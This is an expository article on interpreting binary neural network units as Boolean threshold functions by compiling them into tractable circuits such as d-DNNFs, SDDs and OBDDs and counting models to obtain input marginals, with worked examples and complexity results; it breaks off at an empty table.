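# Tractable circuits and model counting for interpreting neural network units

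## What does it mean to read a network unit as a Boolean function?

An artificial neural network consists of many units, each of which takes in numbers, combines them and passes one number on. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are useful, without providing a description of what any single unit responds to. Interpretability researchers try to supply such descriptions, mostly by running the network on a large set of inputs and looking for a pattern among those that activate the unit.

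An exact approach is possible for a restricted class of networks, those in which every input and every unit's output is 0 or 1. Each unit then computes a Boolean function, the same kind of object as a formula of propositional logic. Computer scientists have worked for decades on ways to answer questions about Boolean functions without trying every input combination. One of these is knowledge compilation, which translates a function once into a form that makes many later questions quick to answer. For example, the compiled form can be used to count how many input combinations make the unit fire, and in how many of those a given input is 1.

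### From weights to a truth table

A unit has one real number for each of its inputs, the weight, and one further number, the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. An activation function then turns this sum into the unit's output. With a step activation, the output is 1 if the sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Moving the bias to the other side of the inequality gives an equivalent rule: the unit fires (outputs 1) exactly when

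w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ,

where the threshold θ is the bias with its sign reversed. A Boolean function that fits this pattern is a threshold function. The weights can be any real numbers; only the inputs and the output must be 0 or 1. A network built from such units is a binary neural network. (The similar word "binarized" usually implies that the weights, too, have only two possible values.)

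Consider a unit small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs, A, B and C, and fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Three binary inputs allow eight combinations:

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
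| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The unit fires on four of the eight possible input combinations: A alone, B alone, A with B, and all three together. In other words, it fires when at least two of these three conditions hold: A is on, B is on, C is off.

The Boolean description depends on the step activation. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. With the same weights and bias, a ReLU unit would output 0.63 on A alone and 1.58 on A with B. One could still study whether its output is positive, but the next layer would receive the numbers rather than a yes or no, so the Boolean description would not carry over to that layer.

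### Models, counts and marginals

In logic, a model of a Boolean function is an assignment of values to its inputs that makes the function true. (This is unrelated to a machine-learning model.) The unit above has four models, so its model count is 4. Dividing the model count by the number of possible assignments, 2ⁿ for n inputs, gives the firing rate, here 4/8 = 1/2.

The marginal of an input is the share of the function's models in which that input is 1:

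marginal of input i = (number of models with xᵢ = 1) / (number of models).

Three of the four models contain A, three contain B, and only one contains C. The marginals are therefore 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4.

Equivalently, the marginal of A is the probability that A is 1 given that the unit fires, when each input is set by a fair coin toss. Before conditioning on firing, this probability is 1/2, which is the baseline for comparison. Conditioning raises the probability for A to 3/4 and lowers it for C to 1/4. An input with a weight of zero stays at exactly 1/2, because flipping it in any model gives another model. The coin tosses assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, including combinations that would never occur in use.

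A and B have the same marginal despite their different weights, 1.15 and 0.95, because marginals depend only on the function, and exchanging A and B in the truth table leaves the set of firing rows unchanged. Many sets of weights give the same function. For example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 would produce the same outputs. The threshold doesn't have to be 0.52 either. With the original weights, the lowest sum on which the unit fires is 0.95 and the highest on which it does not is 0.10, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same function.

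The Boolean function leaves out how far each sum lies above or below the threshold. The sum exceeds the threshold by 0.43 with B alone and by 1.58 with A and B together. This loss doesn't affect the rest of the network, because the step activation passes a 1 to the next layer in both cases. Predicting how a little further training might change the unit would still require the weights.

### Immediate inputs and network inputs

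Units in the first layer of a binary neural network take the network's inputs directly. Units in later layers take the outputs of the layer below, which are also 0 or 1, so every unit, including the output unit, computes a Boolean function of the network's inputs. A unit in a later layer also computes a function of its immediate inputs, and the two functions can be very different.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y. One first-layer unit, g, fires when x + y ≥ 1, meaning at least one input is on. Another, h, fires when x + y ≥ 2, meaning both are on. A third unit takes g and h as inputs and fires when g − h ≥ 1. As a function of g and h, the third unit has a single model, g = 1 with h = 0, so its firing rate is 1/4 and its marginals are 1 for g and 0 for h. As a function of x and y, it is the exclusive or (XOR), which fires when exactly one input is on. This function has two models,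 a firing rate of 1/2, and marginals of 1/2 for both x and y.

Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The count over g and h includes the combination g = 0 with h = 1, which cannot occur in this network because g fires whenever h does. The count over x and y covers only combinations of g and h that can occur, but it is less informative because both marginals equal the value for an input with no effect, even though flipping either x or y always flips the output.

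The third unit can compute XOR because it reads the outputs of other units. No single unit that reads x and y directly can do so, as *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) notes in its catalogue of logic gates made from neurons. To fire on x alone and on y alone, the unit needs two weights that each reach the threshold. To stay off when both inputs are 0, it needs a threshold above 0. The two weights then add up to more than the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

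A network with one hidden layer doesn't have this restriction. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction for any Boolean function that uses one hidden unit for each row of the truth table, which detects exactly that row, and an output that adds up the rows where the function is true. The construction uses ReLU units, but step units would work equally well. It needs 2ᵐ hidden units for m inputs, so it shows that such a network exists but is hardly a practical design. A unit in a later layer is therefore always a threshold function of its immediate inputs, with each input pushing the output in one direction at most, but it can be any Boolean function of the network's inputs.

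### The question, and why listing cannot answer it

In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, Darwiche (2020) considers all the network inputs that make a given neuron fire and asks "what proportion of them set input Xᵢ to 1". That proportion is the marginal. He mentions this question briefly as one example of how to interpret a neuron after compiling it, provided the compiled form allows model counting in polynomial time.

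A small unit doesn't need to be compiled, because a program can list its whole truth table. A filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch of black-and-white pixels has nine inputs, so its table has 512 rows. Thirty inputs give about a billion rows, which is still manageable. The digit classifiers that Darwiche describes take images of 16 × 16 pixels, so a unit that depends on the whole image has 256 inputs and a truth table of 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ rows a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to go through them, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

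Faster hardware will not close a gap of that size, and probably no general algorithm will either. Even deciding whether a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, that is, whether its firing rate exceeds one half, is complete for PP, a complexity class that contains NP. Exact counting, where it is feasible, therefore has to exploit the structure of particular functions.

### Where the idea comes from

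The approach began with a simpler kind of classifier, the naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of a class from several attributes by treating them as independent given the class. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; first presented in 2003) uses the example of a classifier that infers pregnancy from a urine test, a blood test and a scan, and gives a positive answer when the probability is at least 90 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the classifier adds the prior log-odds of pregnancy and one weight of evidence for each test result, then compares the sum with a threshold. With yes-or-no attributes, this is a threshold function in which the prior log-odds serve as the bias.

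The classifier uses probabilities, but its output is a Boolean function of three test results. We can work out from Darwiche's later account of the same example that the answer is positive when the scan is positive, or when the blood and urine tests are both positive. Five of the eight combinations of results give a positive answer, and the marginals are 4/5 for the scan and 3/5 for each of the other tests. Chan and Darwiche also showed that different probabilities can give the same function. The prior probability of pregnancy in the example was 0.87, but any value from 0.684 up to 0.970 would have led to the same decision on every combination of results.

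To avoid listing all instances, they converted the classifier into an ordered decision diagram, a graph that tests the attributes one at a time in a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same decisions. Counting the positive instances then takes time linear in the size of the diagram. The diagrams were small. For a mushroom data set with 22 attributes and about 10¹⁴ possible instances, their best diagram had 43,638 nodes.

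Their purpose was to compare classifiers, for example by counting the instances on which two of them disagree. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) used the same kind of conversion to explain individual decisions. *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to neural networks, and *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) added a more efficient way to compile a single neuron and a case study on handwritten digits. The move to neural networks made Darwiche's question possible, because a naive Bayes classifier has no hidden units to interpret, whereas compiling a network as these papers propose produces a separate circuit for every neuron along the way.

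### Two meanings of "circuit"

The word "circuit" has another meaning in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges represent the flow of information between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that these components are "hypothesized to drive the model's behavior on a task". This hypothesis needs testing, often by fixing all activations outside the circuit to constant values.

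A Boolean circuit is a separate object that a program builds from a unit. It consists of and-gates, or-gates and negated inputs, and it agrees with the unit on every possible input, so there is no hypothesis left to test about its behaviour. Its gates, on the other hand, need not correspond to anything inside the network. One circuit for the three-input unit is

(A and B) or ((A or B) and not C).

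The circuit has four gates that each join two parts, while the unit has only three weights and a bias. Having such a circuit does not by itself make it easy to count models. The part before the middle "or" has two models and the part after it has three, but the unit has four models, not five, because the input with A and B on and C off satisfies both parts.

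## Which circuits make counting easy, and how do they give marginals?

A program can count the models of some circuits in one pass from the inputs to the output, multiplying the counts of the parts at each and-gate and adding them at each or-gate. This method gives correct counts only on circuits that meet three conditions. The circuit (A and B) or ((A or B) and not C), for example, does not meet all three. The conditions are easiest to state for circuits in negation normal form (NNF).

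### Three conditions for counting

An NNF circuit consists of and-gates, or-gates and inverters, with every inverter directly on an input. Its gates therefore combine literals, meaning an input such as A or its negation, not A. Any Boolean circuit can be converted to NNF. "Not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so a program can push all the inverters down to the inputs, and Shi and colleagues note that this at most doubles the size of the circuit. NNF alone therefore cannot make counting easy, because counting would then be easy for every Boolean circuit.

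Decomposability requires that the parts joined by an and-gate share no variables. Any model of one part can then be combined with any model of the other, so their counts multiply. For instance, "A or B" has three models over A and B, and "not C" has one model over C, so "(A or B) and not C" has 3 × 1 = 3 models over all three inputs. Darwiche's *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* gives (A or B) and (not A or C) as an example that breaks the condition, since A appears in both parts. Each part has three models, but the true count is four, not 3 × 3 = 9, because multiplying also counts pairs of models that disagree about A.

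A decomposable NNF circuit is a DNNF. One upward pass through a DNNF shows whether the function has a model. A literal always has one, an or-gate has one if at least one of its parts does, and an and-gate has one if all of its parts do. Without decomposability, the and-gate rule would fail on "A and not A", where each part has a model but the whole has none. According to *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (Beame and Liew, 2018), no efficient method is known for counting the models of DNNFs in general, because the parts of an or-gate may share models.

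Determinism rules out the overlap: on any input, at most one part of an or-gate may be true. Adding the counts then includes no model twice. The circuit at the start of this section breaks the condition at both of its or-gates, since each has two true parts when A and B are on and C is off. A deterministic circuit for the same unit is

(C and A and B) or (not C and (A or (not A and B))).

The two sides of the outer or-gate require opposite values of C, and the two sides of the inner one require opposite values of A. A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic is a d-DNNF. A program can check decomposability just by listing the variables below each and-gate. Determinism depends on what the parts compute, and Beame and Liew know of no efficient algorithm for checking whether a given DNNF is deterministic. Compilers therefore build circuits in ways that guarantee determinism, for example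 by branching on a variable, as the circuit above does with C and A.

One error remains. Suppose each literal counts as 1. In the inner part, A or (not A and B), the branch "A" then counts 1 and the branch "not A and B" counts 1, for a total of 2. But "A or B" has three models. The branch "A" doesn't contain B, so its count of 1 stands for two combinations of A and B. A circuit is smooth if all parts of each or-gate contain the same variables. Joining the short branch to "B or not B" makes it smooth without changing the function:

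(C and A and B) or (not C and ((A and (B or not B)) or (not A and B))).

The left side still has a count of 1. On the right, the branch with A now has a count of 1 × 2 = 2 and the other branch has a count of 1, so the right side has a count of 3. The total is 4, which is correct.

Smoothing can multiply a circuit's size by up to the number of inputs, because every branch may need many such additions. Darwiche calls the growth "quite minimal in practice". *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011; first published by Darwiche and Marquis in 2002) compares circuit types and rates smooth d-DNNFs as succinct as d-DNNFs in general, ignoring polynomial differences in size.

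### Splitting the inputs along a tree

In a d-DNNF, different and-gates may divide the variables in different ways. This doesn't interfere with counting the models of one function, but it makes two circuits harder to combine, for example when describing a unit that takes the outputs of two others as input. If one circuit separates {A, B} from C and the other separates {A, C} from B, a program can't simply match up their parts.

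Structured decomposability requires all and-gates to split their variables according to the same vtree, a binary tree in which every internal node has two children and every leaf is one of the variables. Each and-gate has two inputs and belongs to one node of the vtree. The variables of its first input must lie under the node's left child, and those of its second input under the right child.

A sentential decision diagram (SDD), which Darwiche, in *SDD*, introduced in 2011, adds a stronger form of determinism. At a given node of the vtree, it expresses a function as

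f = (p₁ and s₁) or (p₂ and s₂) or … or (pₖ and sₖ).

The functions p₁ to pₖ, called primes, use only variables from the left of the node, and the functions s₁ to sₖ, called subs, use only variables from the right. Each prime must be true for at least one setting of the left-hand variables, and each setting must make exactly one prime true. The value of f is then the value of that prime's sub. Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, compares this to a multiplexer, a component that selects one of several signals and passes it on. The primes and subs are themselves SDDs for the left and right subtrees, and the decomposition repeats until only literals and the constants true and false remain.

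For the three-input unit, take a vtree with A and B on the left of the root and C on the right. To find the primes, set A and B to each of their four combinations and see which function of C remains. With both on, the unit fires whatever C is. With exactly one on, it fires if C is off. With neither on, it never fires. Combinations that leave the same function of C go into the same prime, so the SDD has three primes:

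| Prime | Models over A and B | Sub | Models over C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | true | 2 | 2 |
| exactly one of A, B | 2 | not C | 1 | 2 |
| neither A nor B | 1 | false | 0 | 0 |

The model count is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4. The sub "true" has two models because C can take either value; a smooth circuit would use "C or not C" instead. Each prime splits further, with A on the left and B on the right. For example, "exactly one of A, B" becomes (A and not B) or (not A and B), where A and not A are the primes.

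To count only the models in which C is 1, a program sets the literal "not C" to 0 and repeats the calculation. The sub "true" counts 1 and the sub "not C" counts 0, which gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 1. C is 1 in one of the four models, so its marginal is 1/4. To count the models in which A is 1, the program sets "not A" to 0 instead. "A and B" still counts 1, "exactly one of A, B" drops to 1, and "neither" drops to 0, so the result is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3. The marginal of A is therefore 3/4, and both marginals match the truth table.

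### Decision diagrams as a special case

The ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is older than the SDD and arises from it when the vtree is right-linear, meaning that every left child is a single variable. The primes at each node are then just X and not X, and the formula becomes

(X and α) or (not X and β).

This means testing X, then using α if X is 1 and β if X is 0. Drawn as a graph, an OBDD is the same kind of ordered decision diagram that Chan and Darwiche converted their classifiers into, but its variables are all yes-or-no.

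For the example unit and the order A, B, C, the diagram needs four test nodes. It starts with A and has a separate node for B on each side:

- If A is 1, the unit fires when B is 1, and otherwise the answer depends on C.
- If A is 0, the unit stays off when B is 0, and otherwise the answer depends on C.

Both paths that depend on C lead to the same node, which gives 1 when C is 0. The same counting rules apply. The C node has one model. The B node reached when A is 1 has 2 + 1 = 3 models, and the B node reached when A is 0 has 1 + 0 = 1, so the total is again 4.

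### Every marginal in two passes

Computing marginals by fixing one input at a time takes a separate pass for each marginal, so a unit with 256 inputs would need 256 passes on top of the original count. Darwiche's counting paper gives a method that needs only two passes, one up and one down, however many inputs there are.

The method treats the count as a polynomial. Write a for the literal A and a′ for the literal not A, and likewise for B and C. With additions at the or-gates and multiplications at the and-gates, the SDD of the unit becomes

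G = ab(c + c′) + (ab′ + a′b)c′.

(The prime "neither A nor B" has dropped out because its sub is false.) Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each model:

G = abc + abc′ + ab′c′ + a′bc′.

Setting all the variables to 1 gives the model count, 4. Now take the partial derivative with respect to a. Every term that contains a loses it, and all other terms disappear:

∂G/∂a = bc + bc′ + b′c′.

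With all variables set to 1, this equals 3, the number of models in which A is on. Similarly, ∂G/∂c = ab = 1 is the number of models in which C is on. This always works for a smooth d-DNNF, because each model contributes one term, and each term contains either the positive or the negative literal of every variable, exactly once.

A program never has to write out these terms, of which there may be astronomically many. It obtains the derivatives from the circuit itself. The upward pass stores the count at each gate. The downward pass then works out, for each gate, how much the final count would change per unit change in the gate's own count. The rules are short:

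1. The gate at the top has derivative 1.
2. Each input of an or-gate receives the or-gate's derivative.
3. Each input of an and-gate receives the and-gate's derivative multiplied by the counts of the other inputs.
4. If a gate or literal feeds several gates, it adds up what it receives from all of them.

In the example, the top or-gate gives derivative 1 to each of the three and-gates below it. The prime "A and B" receives 1 × 2 = 2, since its sub counts 2. The prime "exactly one of A, B" receives 1 × 1 = 1, and "neither" receives 0. The literals then receive the following amounts:

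| Source | A | not A | B | not B | C | not C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prime "A and B" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | | |
| prime "exactly one of A, B" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| prime "neither A nor B" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| sub "C or not C" | | | | | 1 | 1 |
| sub "not C" | | | | | | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Dividing the totals for A, B and C by the model count, 4, gives the marginals 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4. The totals for an input and its negation must add up to the model count, which is a convenient way to check an implementation.

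The downward pass is backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how a neural network's error depends on each weight. Here it runs on the Boolean circuit and gives exact counts. Both passes visit each wire once, so the number of arithmetic operations grows linearly with the size of the circuit. A model count over 256 inputs can have 78 digits, so a program needs exact integers of arbitrary length or has to accept rounding.

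For large circuits, smoothing before counting used to be the slow step. Circuits compiled from probabilistic models often have millions of edges, and the only known smoothing algorithm took quadratic time, according to Shih, Beame and colleagues (2019) in *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits*. They found an almost linear-time algorithm for circuits that follow a vtree. When the variables are listed in the order of the vtree's leaves, those missing from a branch form at most two unbroken runs, and different branches can share the gates added for these runs. The smoothed circuit generally no longer follows the vtree, but counting doesn't require it to. They also gave an algorithm that finds all the marginals in linear time without smoothing, as long as all literal weights are positive and the algorithm can use subtraction and division.

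### Other questions the derivatives answer

Darwiche didn't develop the two passes to interpret neural networks. He wanted to update the conclusions of a reasoning system when someone adds, withdraws or reverses an assumption. The same calculation shows how a unit responds to small changes in one particular input. Suppose that A is on and B and C are off, so the unit fires. Setting a, b′ and c′ to 1 and the other three variables to 0 gives G = 1. The derivative for the opposite literal of each input then shows what would happen if that input alone flipped:

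- ∂G/∂a′ = bc′ = 0, so turning A off would stop the unit from firing.
- ∂G/∂b = ac + ac′ + a′c′ = 1, so it would still fire with B on.
- ∂G/∂c = ab = 0, so turning C on would stop it.

For a unit that looks at an image, two passes would thus identify every pixel whose change, by itself, would switch the unit off.

Differentiating twice gives counts for pairs of inputs. For A and B, ∂²G/∂a∂b = c + c′ = 2, so two of the four models contain both. If A and B were independent among the models, the share would be 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 instead of 1/2, so when the unit fires, they are slightly less likely to be on together than if they were independent. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013; first presented in 2000) derives rules of this kind for probability distributions. Finding the counts for all pairs at once multiplies the computation by about the number of variables.

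Counts with several inputs fixed can also help explain individual decisions. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) look for a small set of features that, once fixed at their actual values, keeps the classifier's decision the same for more than a chosen share of all settings of the other features. In the example, fixing A at 1 makes the unit fire on three of the four settings of B and C, and also fixing B at 1 makes it fire on both settings of C. Deciding whether a small enough set exists is extremely hard for arbitrary Boolean circuits. For several tractable circuit types, Izza and colleagues showed that a program can, in polynomial time, find a set from which no single feature can be dropped, by repeatedly fixing features and counting models.

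### Weighted counting

So far every literal has counted as 1. In weighted model counting, each literal has a weight, and the weight of a model is the product of the weights of its literals. The weighted count is the sum of these products over all models. New weights change only the numbers at the circuit's leaves, so the function can be compiled once and only the two passes repeated for each set of weights.

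If the weight of each input is the probability that it is on, and the weight of its negation is the probability that it is off, the weighted count is the probability that the unit fires when the inputs are independent. Suppose that A is on with probability 0.9, while B and C are still fair coin tosses. The primes now have the weights 0.45 (A and B), 0.5 (exactly one) and 0.05 (neither). The subs have the weights 1, 0.5 and 0, so the unit fires with probability

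0.45 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.7.

The marginals come from the derivatives as before, with one extra step. Taking the derivative with respect to a literal removes that literal's weight, so the program has to multiply by it again. For C, the derivative is 0.45, the weight of "A and B". Multiplying by C's weight, 0.5, and dividing by the weighted count, 0.7, gives a marginal of about 0.32, up from 0.25. The marginal of B falls from 0.75 to about 0.68, and that of A rises to about 0.96. Each marginal depends on the weights of all the inputs, so it can change even when the unit stays the same. Which weights suit a unit depends on the inputs it receives.

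Giving every literal a weight of 1/2 yields the firing rate directly and without smoothing, since a missing variable would contribute a factor of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. On the d-DNNF from the start of this section, before smoothing, the left side has weight 1/8 and the right side has weight 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8. The sum is 1/2, the correct firing rate. With weights of 1, the same circuit would give a model count of 3 instead of 4.

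### What the structure costs

Darwiche arranges the main questions about Boolean functions by difficulty, and each has a type of circuit on which a program can answer it in linear time:

| Question | Difficulty for an arbitrary circuit | Circuit that makes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| Does any input make the function true? (SAT) | NP-complete | DNNF |
| Do most inputs make it true? (MajSAT) | PP-complete | smooth d-DNNF |
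| Can some inputs be set so that most settings of the others make it true? (E-MajSAT) | NP^PP-complete | SDD with a suitable vtree |
| Do most settings of some inputs have this effect? (MajMajSAT) | PP^PP-complete | SDD with a suitable vtree |

NP contains the problems whose positive answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. For SAT, a single model is such a proof. PP contains problems about majorities, which a model count answers immediately. In the classes NP^PP and PP^PP, the machine can also get the answer to any PP problem in one step. If a program could turn every Boolean circuit into a d-DNNF in polynomial time, every problem in PP could be solved in polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes. Compilation must therefore be slow for some functions, and for some of these the resulting d-DNNF is enormous.

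Each added condition on a circuit tends to increase its size. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* ranks DNNF as the most succinct, followed by d-DNNF, then free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which may test variables in a different order on each path, and then OBDDs. SDDs lie between d-DNNFs and OBDDs. Every OBDD is an SDD, so an SDD with a well-chosen vtree is never larger than the best OBDD, apart from differences in notation. For some time, nobody knew whether an SDD could be exponentially smaller.

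Bova (2016), in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, proved this with the hidden weighted bit function. If i of the n input bits are 1, the function outputs the value of bit i, or 0 if all bits are 0. For example, 0110 contains two ones and its second bit is 1, so the output is 1. An OBDD for this function has exponential size in any variable order, because the diagram can't determine which bit to output until it has read every bit, and until then it has to distinguish too many combinations. Bova's SDD uses primes such as "exactly i bits are 1, and bit i is one of them". There are 2n primes, and each needs only a running count and the value of one bit, so the total size grows no faster than n³.

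No single unit could compute this function from three or more bits. Turning on the third bit changes the output from 1 to 0 when the first two are 10, but from 0 to 1 when they are 01. In a threshold function, turning on a given input can change the output in only one direction. Bova's result therefore matters less for a unit as a function of its direct inputs than for a unit in a later layer as a function of the network's inputs.

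SDDs do not always have such an advantage. Beame and Liew found simple functions with small FBDDs for which every SDD is exponentially large. Their proof considers two people who each know about half of the inputs. If a function has a small SDD, the inputs can be divided so that the two people can compute its value by exchanging only a few bits. A function that requires a long exchange under every such division therefore can't have a small SDD. They also found that, for a common class of database queries, the SDD is small only when the OBDD is small too. *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2018) shows that SDDs do better against decision diagrams that may read all the variables several times in the same order. For any fixed number of passes, SDDs match the size of these diagrams up to a polynomial factor, and for some functions they are exponentially smaller.

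### Combining circuits and choosing a vtree

SDDs can be large, but they are easy to negate and combine. To negate an SDD, a program keeps the primes and negates the subs, which takes linear time. In the example unit, the sub true becomes false, not C becomes C, and false becomes true. The new count is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, the number of inputs on which the unit is off. To join two SDDs with "and", the program pairs each prime of one with each prime of the other, drops the pairs that can't be true together, and joins their subs in the same way. For SDDs of sizes s and t on the same vtree, this takes time proportional to at most s × t. The same method and time bound apply to "or".

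Circuits that follow a vtree but whose primes need not form a partition lack this guarantee. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) proves that negating such a circuit, or joining two with "or", can produce a circuit that is more than polynomially larger. A program that builds a network's function gate by gate needs these operations constantly, so SDDs suit it better.

The bound of s × t may no longer hold if primes that have the same sub after a conjunction are merged. Merging them gives a compressed SDD. Apart from trivial differences, a function has only one compressed SDD on a given vtree, so a program can tell whether two units compute the same function by comparing their diagrams. But merging can also make an SDD exponentially larger if the vtree stays the same. This happens with the hidden weighted bit function. All its subs are true or false, so merging would leave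 just two primes, the function itself and its negation, and on Bova's vtree these would have to be exponentially large OBDDs. Bova avoided the problem by modifying the function, and proved that the modified version has a small compressed SDD and still no small OBDD. A long chain of operations can also cause exponential growth, since every step may multiply the sizes.

The size of an SDD also depends heavily on its vtree. One example is the function (x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (x₂₀ and y₂₀). If the root of the vtree separates the x variables from the y variables, each of the 2²⁰ settings of the x variables leaves a different function of the y variables, which checks whether any y is on whose x is also on. A compressed SDD then needs over a million primes at the root alone. If the vtree instead keeps each x next to its y, the SDD's size grows only in proportion to the number of pairs.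 Programs can search for a better vtree by rotating parts of the tree or swapping its branches, and keeping the changes that shrink the SDD.

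## How is a trained unit turned into such a circuit?

A compiler can build the decision diagram of a single unit by setting its inputs one at a time and adding up the weights of those that are on. The inputs already set affect the unit's output only through this running sum. If two settings of the same inputs reach the same sum, the compiler gives them the same node and works out the rest only once.

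With real-valued weights, two running sums are rarely equal, but they can share a node if they lead to the same output for every setting of the remaining inputs. The example unit fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Since turning C on subtracts 1.05, the running sum after A and B must be at least 0.52 for the unit to fire with C off, and at least 1.57 for it to fire with C on. If the sum is at least 0.52 but below 1.57, the unit fires only when C is off. The sum is 1.15 if only A is on and 0.95 if only B is on, so these two cases share a node. If A and B are both on, the sum is 2.10 and the unit fires whatever C is. If both are off, the sum is 0 and the unit never fires.

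### How large a unit's diagram can become

Chan and Darwiche's compiler merges partial settings in this way. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) derives their bound on the diagram's size from two limits on the number of nodes at each level. Suppose the compiler has set k of the n inputs.

- There are only 2ᵏ ways to set k inputs, so the level has at most 2ᵏ nodes.
- The other n − k inputs can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts. Each amount gives one point on the line of running sums at which an outcome changes, so the line splits into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 ranges. In the lowest range the unit never fires and in the highest it always does. Neither needs a node, which leaves at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

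The first limit doubles from level to level while the second roughly halves. They cross in the middle, so the diagram has on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² nodes and takes on the order of n2ⁿᐟ² time to build. For three inputs, the limits add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 nodes, exactly what the example unit needs. A filter with nine inputs needs at most 57 nodes, compared with 511 in a full decision tree. For 256 inputs, however, the limit is about 10³⁹ nodes.

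These bounds hold for every variable order, though a good order can make the diagram much smaller. Shi and colleagues note that the algorithm is much more efficient than the bounds suggest.

No compiler is likely to be fast on every unit, because compiling a unit into an OBDD is NP-hard. One can show this using the partition problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly half the list's total. Suppose two units both have these numbers as weights, and the first has a threshold of half the total while the second has a threshold one more than that. The first unit fires whenever the second does, and also on any input whose weighted sum is exactly half the total. Their model counts therefore differ exactly when the partition problem has a solution.

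With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the thresholds are 8 and 9. The first unit has five models and the second has three. The first unit's two extra models are 8 alone and 3 with 5, the two halves of the solution. A program that compiled every unit in polynomial time could count both sets of models and so solve the partition problem, which is NP-complete. The same argument applies to SDDs and any other form that allows counting in polynomial time.

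### Whole-number weights

The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are large. If they are small, many subsets have the same sum, and a program can group those subsets together. The same method works for a unit whose weights and threshold are whole numbers, since its running sum can take only a limited number of values.

Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the threshold and all the weights. Shi and colleagues describe a table with one row for each of the n inputs and at most 2W columns, one for each value that may still matter. Each cell becomes a node of the diagram, and filling it takes constant time because its two successors are cells in the next row. The diagram therefore has O(nW) nodes and takes O(nW) time to build.

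The example unit computes the same function as A + B − C ≥ 1, for which W is 4. In the order A, B, C, the construction reaches six cells:

| Next input | Running sum | If the input is 1 | If the input is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | go to B, sum 1 | go to B, sum 0 |
| B | 1 | go to C, sum 2 | go to C, sum 1 |
| B | 0 | go to C, sum 1 | go to C, sum 0 |
| C | 2 | total 1, fires | total 2, fires |
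| C | 1 | total 0, off | total 1, fires |
| C | 0 | total −1, off | total 0, off |

The four settings of A and B give only three different sums, because A alone and B alone both give 1, so C has three cells. When the sum is 2 or 0, C doesn't affect the output, so the compiler replaces those cells with the constants 1 and 0 respectively. The reduced OBDD then has four decision nodes, one for A, two for B and one for C.

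The construction takes polynomial time only when the weights are small. Each additional decimal digit in the weights makes W about ten times as large.

### What happens when real weights are rounded?

To use this method on a trained unit, a program multiplies the weights and bias by a constant and drops the digits after the decimal point. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) describes scaling the numbers so that the largest has absolute value 10ᵖ, where p is the number of digits to keep, and then rounding them down. For a unit with 256 inputs, W is then at most about 257 × 10ᵖ, so nW can reach 6.6 million at two digits and 6.6 billion at five.

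Shi and colleagues trained ten single units, from different random starting points, to tell 0 from 1 in black-and-white images from USPS, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each unit read all 256 pixels of an image. They then compiled each unit at increasing precision. Average accuracy on test images was about 97.8 per cent with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five, all ten runs ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern.

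So a unit needs little precision to classify digits well. But an OBDD built from rounded weights is exact only for the rounded unit, which may compute a different function from the trained one. Applying Tang and colleagues' rounding rule to the example unit shows both outcomes:

| Largest weight after scaling | Condition for firing | Models | Marginals of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
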